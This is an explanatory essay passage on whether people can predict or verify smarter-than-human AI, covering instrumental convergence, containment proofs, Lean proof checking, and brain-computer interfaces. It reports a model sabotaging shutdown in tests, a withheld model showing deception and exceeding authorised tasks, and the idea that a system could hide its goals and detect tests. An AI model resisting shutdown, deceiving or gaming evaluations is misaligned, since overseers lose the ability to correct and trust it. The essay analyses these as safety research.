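Vinge ran into this problem as a writer. He never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected a similar attempt. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Campbell's letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character talk fast and know a lot, but can't give the character a plan cleverer than any the author can think of.

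In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the same idea to history. He expected that people would have to discard their models of the future once technology produced minds smarter than ours. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in some deeper way. For example, a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years of dog life might never reach a single human insight. His argument is more worrying for strong superhumanity, because people could eventually retrace the steps of a mind that was only faster.

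The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, people can learn the best moves, so a smarter opponent can't find better ones.

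A reader of that page objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. They could, though it would take an absurdly long time. AI developers do something similar when they run a system to see what it does, but they learn only how it behaves in the situations they think to test. Vinge's argument is about what people can foresee without running the system.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

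Chess ratings show how much people can still predict. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.76 per game, and one with an 800-point lead has an expected score of about 0.99. A spectator who doesn't know how a knight moves can use this formula to predict that the player with the 800-point lead will score about 99 points in 100 games. But a spectator who could predict each of that player's moves, in any position, would play just as well. Predicting each move with 90 per cent accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the spectator would get every move right in only about 1.5 per cent of 40-move games, and one bad move can lose a game.

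In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can sometimes predict the outcome of a more capable mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. To guess Kasparov's next move, he can only look for the best move himself, and he would do the same for a weaker grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his guesses about moves, but it affects which player he expects to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but can be confident of arriving.

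Arbital adds a thought experiment in which a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The player makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but should expect to do far better against RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the player missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably just weak.

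Some commenters were unimpressed, since we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without calculating its bounces, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another commenter answered that we could work out where the ball would end up if we knew the probability of every bounce, whereas we couldn't predict Kasparov's win from the probabilities of his moves without knowing that he is trying to win. A third pointed out that we can likewise predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it makes the prediction less mysterious but no less useful. We can make the same kind of prediction about any system that corrects its course towards a goal, provided we know the goal and the system is good enough at reaching it.

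We often don't know an AI system's goal. People who watched the coin-collecting program described earlier were confident about its goal, but they were wrong. Even a correct prediction of the result can leave out what matters most. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Someone could have correctly predicted that it would find a cure without foreseeing that it would give people cancer to do so.

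### What almost any goal requires

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict a superintelligent agent. We could predict it from the goal its designers successfully gave it, or from human motives it inherited because its makers copied a human brain. We may also be able to make some predictions without knowing its goal, by working out what would help with almost any goal.

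Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the case for self-protection to one example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people turning it off.

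Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. A system whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach couldn't finish if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that even if it didn't fear death. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then stop counting. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people in modern societies file their tax returns, for all sorts of reasons, without having a drive to do so.

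This kind of reasoning doesn't require anyone to imagine being the machine, which is why Benson-Tilsen allowed it as a possible exception to the twin-context argument. It can also work backwards. In Arbital's example of a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that somebody intelligent designed them, without knowing what the power was for.

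Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar mathematically in 2021. In a much simpler version, an agent can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose any of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, there is a 3 in 4 chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100. Most possible preferences therefore favour staying on, but developers don't pick a system's preferences at random.

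Philosophers who have examined the thesis closely tend to accept part of it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but doubts that we can predict much from it. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a ship is more useful than a laboratory for crossing the sea, but less useful for making a vaccine. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost total power.

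### Does the machine have to be a single-minded goal-seeker?

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's chess robot example, arguing that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. Deep Blue could not try to stop someone unplugging it, because that isn't a chess move. This is right about Deep Blue, but it is much less reassuring about a language model that can run commands on the computer it depends on, because the model can then consider switching things off.

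Thorstad (2026) makes a better objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents will pursue them. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And most people who want some power don't want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will disempower humanity therefore has to show that those systems would want power that much and care that little about the consequences. Thorstad also notes, without pursuing the point, that many of these arguments assume AI systems optimise goals. It isn't obvious whether a language model's goals would belong to its weights, a persona or a single conversation.

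Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving people tumours, and explained why. As Thorstad argues, this counts against the idea that a machine must take such instructions absurdly literally. But it shows only what the model writes when someone asks about an obviously terrible plan, and a model can describe the right action without taking it.

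Tests of what models do are more informative. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they stated plainly in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the problems. They concluded that the model had been confused about what people wanted and wasn't trying to preserve itself.

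That reading is sensible, but it counts against Omohundro less than it seems to, because he never claimed that machines would value survival for its own sake. A system that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is doing what he predicted, and the clearer instructions were the kind of explicit counteraction he had in mind. The experiment does suggest that the tendency can be easy to counteract, at least in a model of that period on a task with little at stake.

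More capable models are not always better behaved. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, internal safety tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This weakens Thorstad's suggestion that errors about goals become rarer as systems grow more capable, though neither problem is close to an attempt at world domination.

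### Can one program check every program?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims to prove that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. The argument starts from Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program *H* could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs *H* on its own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, stopping if the output is "runs forever" and looping forever if the output is "stops". *H* would be wrong about that program, so no such *H* can exist.

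Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that a program called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. They take any program *T* with any input *I* and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The second step happens only if the first one finishes, so the new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist either. A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 extends this result to every property of what a program does, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

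The proof is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, points out that no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers want to know about the particular program they are working on, and they can write it so that it is easy to check.

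The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious checker. A checker that approved only programs with no loops, and no other way of repeating themselves, would never approve one that ran forever. It would also reject many harmless programs, but that may be an acceptable tradeoff.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that methods for proving that software is correct only work on restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program isn't far-fetched, since today's AI agents write and run new code all the time. But people can require that code to pass a cautious checker, or confine it to a machine where it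 can't do much damage. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate as far as we like, though never to zero.

Testing a system on every possible input may be feasible in principle but hopeless in practice. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so someone could test it on every input. But a message of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2^8,000 possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The paper therefore suggests adding a filter after the network that replaces any output a "judge" program rejects with a safe one. This guarantees that the judge approves every output, but it guarantees safety only if somebody can write a judge that recognises harm, including harm from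 a series of outputs that each look fine.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot settle in general whether a machine has a given trait. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, but proves that no general method can tell whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

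That conclusion goes too far. A program could print "hello" once, then rewrite itself to print it twice, then three times, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but we can still prove that it would never print anything else. Gumbau Mezquita could rightly reply that this program is nothing like an AGI. But the theorem shows only that no single method could certify every AGI, which leaves open whether some AGIs could be certified.

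### Proofs that few people follow

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while, but checking 83 × 97 takes a minute. In mathematics, a less capable mind can now check a more capable one's work on a huge scale.

A proof in Lean, the language used for the Navier–Stokes proof, consists of steps small enough for a simple program to check each one against the rules of logic. Checking them requires no understanding of the subject and works the same way whether the proof came from an expert or an untrusted machine. People still have to read the statement being proved, because if it defines a term wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different claim from the one they intended.

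In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent came with proof code. Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computational problems, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the work came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could be sure of the result before many of them understood it, though understanding soon followed. Understanding may take much longer when nobody manages to simplify the proof.

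Researchers have responded by testing people's understanding separately. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a similar appeal asking hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them.

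Many young mathematicians are worried about their future. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), and about 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts.

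### Judging goals without a checker

Something like the proof checker Lean would be very useful for checking a machine's goals, but nobody can write "this system will not harm people" as precisely as mathematicians can write what they want proved. This is why Melo and colleagues have to assume that a judge already exists. A proof also stays the same after someone checks it, while a system's goals matter most in situations it hasn't met yet.

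Parts of the problem can be made precise. Engineers can define what it means for a program never to send data outside a company's network, and an AI system could write such a program together with a proof that it meets that definition. People could then use the program without trusting the system that wrote it. Melo and colleagues cite a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark to build powerful AI entirely from components with proven safety properties. This may work well for software but badly for advice, because no formal statement captures what makes medical or political advice good.

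For everything else, people have to weigh evidence. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

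STOC's video rule wouldn't help much here either. A person who explains a proof well has probably understood it, but a model's account of itself can be fluent and wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way. Evaluators can instead use a model's supposed goal to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and then check the prediction. They can do this without foreseeing its exact moves, but a system that hid its goals and could tell when it was being tested might pass every time.

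## What could brain–computer interfaces change?

People have to judge a machine's goals with brains that can relate only about four things at once. Some technologists hope to improve the brain, mainly with brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both.

### Reading from the brain

Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to make better use of the rest.

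A program called a decoder turns the spikes into a command. If *r* is how fast the neurons near an electrode are firing, *b* is their usual rate and *w* is a weight, a simple decoder for a cursor might use

speed to the right = *w*₁(*r*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *b*₂) + …

Suppose the first electrode usually picks up 20 spikes a second and now picks up 30, while the second has dropped from 30 to 25. With weights of 0.2 and −0.4, the cursor moves right at (0.2 × 10) + (−0.4 × −5) = 4 centimetres a second. Researchers find the weights by asking the person to try to move towards known targets and fitting the formula to the spikes they record.

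To decode speech, a neural network estimates many times a second which speech sound the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks a likely sentence that fits those sounds. The accuracy score therefore depends on both the brain signals and the language model's ability to predict likely sentences.

In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but about one word in four was wrong. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He used his implant independently every day for two years, at about 56 words a minute and with 99 per cent accuracy. Over three years, then, accuracy improved greatly but speed did not.

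Several other teams reported results in the autumn of 2026. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who has one implant for speech sounds and another for the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. After more than a month of training, the system decoded about 80 characters a minute from her attempted speech with over 95 per cent accuracy, and about 110 from silent speech with over 90 per cent. The American company Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* describes a system that speaks in the voice a patient had before falling ill.

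Implants can also let people control machines. In July 2026, Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese overview of the company. The overview describes Neuralink's technology as still in clinical validation.

Few people have these devices. A 2024 review counted 67 participants in trials of implanted BCIs over about 25 years. Neuralink said that 12 people had its implant by September 2025 and that 21 had joined its trials by January 2026. Everyone in these speech and movement trials had lost abilities through illness or injury. The results show how much of a lost ability an implant can restore, but nobody has yet shown that one improves any ability in a healthy person.

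### Writing to the brain

A device writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. In a 2021 study, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. His typical time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2 when they also stimulated the part of his brain that handles touch each time the robotic hand made contact with an object.

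Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, called attempts to do it with electrodes in the eye "altogether unsuccessful", because everyone with such an implant was still legally blind. That verdict is now out of date. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a chip for people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. The chip sits under the retina and receives images from a camera in a pair of glasses. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read clearly smaller letters than before. But they saw in black and white and had to train for months to use the chip.

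When a device reads from the brain, researchers can adjust the decoder until its output matches what the person was trying to do. But a device that writes to the brain uses current that excites many neighbouring neurons, regardless of what each normally does, and it is mostly the person who has to learn what the resulting sensation means.

### The case for upgrading people

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people become "symbiotic with AI". He argues that "we have a bandwidth problem" because people think much faster than they can type. An implant that removed this delay might let them work with an AI system at the system's pace. Paradromics also describes its technology as a way to "restore and enhance" human abilities.

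The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb made a broader case in a 2023 essay, *We have to Upgrade*. He thinks that AGI is inevitable, that people as they are now will soon lose control of it, and that it probably won't care about the same things they do. Even if it obeyed people, he argues, some would use it to do terrible things. He concludes that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent too, and that BCIs are a step in that direction.

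McCaleb's last premise makes his conclusion harder to reach. If the danger is that cruel or foolish people will gain more power, an implant that only made everyone cleverer would increase that danger. McCaleb sees this and says people must also become wiser, but engineers learn nothing about how to make people wiser from restoring speech.

*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a self-described speculative essay, is more optimistic about the engineering. It argues that brains and artificial neural networks represent things in such similar ways that fairly simple mathematics could translate between them. On this view, people could then download skills, share memories and communicate with machines without words, and the only fundamental obstacle is how much information an interface can carry into and out of the brain.

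### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister think Musk is wrong about where the delay comes from. They estimate that human behaviour, including perception and thought, runs at about 10 bits per second, roughly the pace of fast typing.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. More generally, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so an event that was certain to happen carries none. English text is very predictable. A reader who sees "the capital of Franc" gains almost nothing from the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit on average. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and the usual convention counts a word as five characters:

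2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they make no difference to the text.

To check whether slow fingers explained the result, Zheng and Meister looked at feats in which people take in information first and act on it later.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
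|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |

Even these champions' rates are close to the typist's, although a person's eyes take in more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

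One of Neuralink's own tests supports the same conclusion. Participants click on a target square in a large grid, and the score depends on how many squares they could have chosen. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, each correct click is worth about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

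### How solid is the estimate?

Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on how well the message can be predicted. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites two estimates, 39 bits per second counted by sounds and 13 counted by words. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, explains that the higher figure comes from predicting each syllable only from the one before it. Kamper used better predictors on English audiobooks and estimated about 28 bits per second with a small neural network and about 25 with a much larger one that worked from ordinary spelling.

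At the audiobooks' pace of about 160 words a minute, Zheng and Meister's method gives 13 bits per second. Their figure could therefore be too low by a factor of two. Their survey also includes some higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a different objection in The New York Times (2024). He said that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also applies the estimate only to language, reading and deliberate choice. Musk's argument requires a fast stream of conscious thought, so Sauerbrei's objection doesn't help it much.

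People may have a faster stream of thought that no task has measured. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. He treats the size of any hidden stream as an open question, but doubts that it is thousands of times faster. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube looks complicated, but it takes only one decision, and the hands, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest.

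Even if human thought is this slow, an implant may need to record far more than 10 bits per second. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an interest in the matter, compares the problem to photographing a number plate. The number takes only a few dozen bits to send, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle also objects to measuring experience by the decisions it produces. A player who throws a ball left for a cat and right for a dog makes a one-bit choice each time, but someone who just told a robot "left" or "right" would miss the experience of playing.

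Bits also don't measure how much a decision matters or how much thought went into it. The decision to stop a training run might be one bit. A person could steer a very capable machine with a few such decisions an hour, if they understood enough to make them well.

### Bostrom's and Shulman's doubts

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that healthy people have little to gain from implants. Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the skull. The eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting this data. Receiving more data would not help anyone think faster unless the brain could make sense of it.

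*Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, notes that communication has different limits in each direction. People can speak to an agent at up to about 20 bits per second, and dictation software is already close to that. There is more room to improve what the agent shows them, since it can choose a diagram instead of a paragraph. The paper suggests that a good diagram conveys orders of magnitude more information per second. That is true of what reaches the eye, but Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that the viewer takes in far less. Still, viewers can look again at the part they need, and using a diagram doesn't require surgery.

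Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied to McCaleb in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He argues that the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. In his view, an AGI that was trying to help people would understand what they wanted from ordinary speech, and one that wasn't trying to help should not have access to their brains, especially not the ability to write to them.

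Shulman also thinks enhancement could not keep people level with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. AI systems would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so a combined human and machine would soon be almost entirely machine. He thinks better brains would help mainly if they came early enough for people to make better decisions about the first AGI. He does see promise in reading brains, which might let the leaders of the United States and China check that the other was telling the truth if they signed a treaty on AI.

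A device that could do that would also raise privacy problems, which have already come up in patients. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent of the words correct. They also found that a decoder could pick up some inner speech participants had not meant to share, such as silent counting. One of their solutions was a password the user had to think before the decoder would start. Jiang argues that people have to select and confirm what a device says on their behalf, because a word can become active in the brain without being what they want to say. This confirmation takes time, which limits how much faster than speech a BCI could be.

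### Memory and speed

Researchers have built implants that aim to improve memory, but they mostly help people store things for later. They do not enlarge working memory.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested such a device on eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. The hippocampus helps form new memories. Participants saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how activity passed from one part of the hippocampus to the next when each person remembered correctly, and used these recordings to build a model. Then, while the person studied new images, they stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Performance improved by about 35 per cent.

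A 2024 follow-up by Brent Roeder and colleagues had less impressive results. They gave 14 people stimulation patterns meant to help them remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed noticeably in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. Stimulation helped most in people whose memory was already impaired.

In 2019 Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen improved working memory in older people by passing weak currents through the scalp. People aged 60 to 76 did about as well as people in their twenties for at least 50 minutes afterwards. This too restored an ability that had declined. Nobody has shown that an implant lets a healthy young adult relate six variables at once instead of four. People who need to keep track of more can already write things down.

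An implant could greatly speed up communication for someone who can't speak or type, but it would do little for someone who can. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the speed limit on conscious thought. Meister points out that the limit would matter much less if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, but nobody knows why they can't, so engineers don't know what they would have to change.

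### New senses

The strongest evidence is for giving people information that their own senses don't supply, and some of it comes from devices that need no surgery. In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, which reproduced a video camera's image on the sitter's skin. Xie and Alanwar recount that blind people learned to recognise objects and faces with it, and eventually perceived them as being in front of the camera rather than on their backs. This happened only when they moved the camera themselves; if somebody else moved it, they felt only a pattern of tickling.

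A device can also supply a sense that no human has. In a 2005 experiment by Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues, four people spent six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. Two of them said they came to perceive space differently, while the other two mostly felt the buzzing.

In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues did something similar with brain implants in rats. They fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to the brain area that handles touch from the whiskers. The stronger the infrared light, the more often the implant stimulated that area. At first the rats rubbed their faces, as if something had touched their whiskers. After about four weeks, they used the signals to find which of several ports was giving off infrared light and would therefore provide water.

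The rats gained information about something invisible to them, but the experiment can't show whether they had a new kind of experience or just felt touches on their whiskers and learned what these meant. The same doubt applied to people who learned to echolocate. But new information may be enough for understanding other minds. Someone who could feel an electric field might notice things about an electric fish that other biologists miss, without knowing what it is like to be the fish.

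### From a signal to a concept

An implant might also give people concepts they lack, but signalling when a concept applies would not be enough. Suppose engineers took one of the concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and calculated how strongly it applied to each chess position. They could send that score to an electrode in a player's brain, so that the player felt a tingle in one finger whenever the concept applied. The player could then reliably detect the concept but would still not understand it.

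To turn the signal into a concept, the player would have to learn what the positions have in common, what to do in them and how the idea combines with others they know. They would have to learn this from examples, as the grandmasters did, until they could recognise the concept with the implant switched off. A lamp beside the board could give the same signal. An implant would be better only if it could deliver many signals at once and the player could take them in without attending to each one.

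The hope in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* is to skip this learning by translating a model's internal activity directly into brain activity. If *x* is the list of numbers describing the model's activity and *y* the matching activity in a person's brain, the simplest translation is

*y* = *A* × *x*

where *A* is a table of weights. To find *A*, researchers would need many pairs of *x* and *y* that stand for the same thing. They could get them by showing the same pictures to the model and the person. This might work well for herons and bridges. But if the person lacks a concept, there is no *y* to pair with the model's *x*. The formula would still produce a pattern of brain activity, because it produces one for any input, but nothing guarantees that the pattern would mean anything to the person.

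Brains also differ from person to person. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes having to collect data from each patient separately as a major barrier to making speech decoders widely available. If engineers must almost start over with each new brain to decode familiar words, one recording of an unfamiliar concept is unlikely to work in everyone.

Experiments on monkeys suggest how much a brain can change. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor using a decoder that converted activity in their motor cortex into movement, then changed how the decoder did this. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder needed only combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but mostly failed if it needed combinations outside that range. In 2019, however, Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could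 learn to produce new combinations over several days if the researchers trained them in small steps. Brains can therefore learn to do things they don't do naturally, but this takes practice and is easier when each step is close to what they can already do.

Jiang makes a similar argument about skills. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, muscles and hearing, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not produce a pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Facts and abstract ideas do not depend on the body in the same way, and he leaves open whether anyone could write them directly into a brain. But an abstract idea depends on other ideas. Someone who received the concept of a mortgage without the concepts of debt or a house would understand little of it.

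### Borrowing another mind

People misjudge other minds partly because they use their own as a model. Connecting to the other mind instead might help, and a few experiments have linked human brains directly.

In BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco and colleagues described in 2019, groups of three people played a simplified version of Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. They answered by looking at one of two lights flashing at different speeds, which produced different rhythms in the electrical activity at their scalps. The third person could not see where the block would land. A magnetic coil over the back of that person's head made them see a flash of light for "rotate" and none for "don't rotate". The two senders then had a second round in which they could correct a mistake. After that round, the five groups tested made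 the right choice 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Each sender transmitted one bit per round, which they could have done much faster by nodding. The receivers also learned nothing about how the game looked to the senders. They understood the flash only because everyone had agreed beforehand what it meant, as with a word.

A richer connection between brains might carry more. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their brains, and their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. But their brains have been connected since before birth, and both are human, are the same age and developed in the same surroundings.

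Benson-Tilsen's twin-context argument applies again when a brain is connected to a machine, because the effects of a goal or concept depend on the rest of the mind that has it. Even if an implant could reproduce the exact equivalent of an AI system's pattern in someone's brain, the pattern could have quite different effects there than in the machine. The person might even feel that they understood the system while predicting its behavior less accurately than before. Finding out would require testing their predictions against those of people without the implant.

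### Which will come first?

McCaleb estimated in 2023 that upgrading people would take about 15 years, with a wide margin of error. He expected AGI in three or four years and a loss of human control two or three years after that. By his figures, the loss of control would come around 2029 and the upgrade around 2038, so he wanted to delay the loss of control and speed up the upgrade.

Some commenters thought he was too optimistic about the upgrade. One argued that even if scientists had a reliable way to make chimpanzees much more intelligent, adapting it for people and testing it would probably take 15 years. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancing human intelligence, but came to think that such enhancement was 50 to 75 years away and that AGI was much closer. They left the field for AI safety and concluded that slowing AI down would be easier than speeding up the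 research on brains.

Progress since then supports the sceptics. Between 2023 and 2026, speech implants went from getting a quarter of the words wrong to working well enough for daily use at home, but their users still communicate at about half the speed of a fast typist. Over the same period, AI systems went from making mistakes in school mathematics to producing hundreds of research papers that experts are still trying to absorb.

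AI could also speed up research on the brain. Shulman expects that an advanced AGI could quickly develop ways to copy a whole human brain into a computer, which he thinks would probably do far more than any implant. But people would have to decide whether to trust the AGI's designs before they had the better minds meant to help with such decisions.
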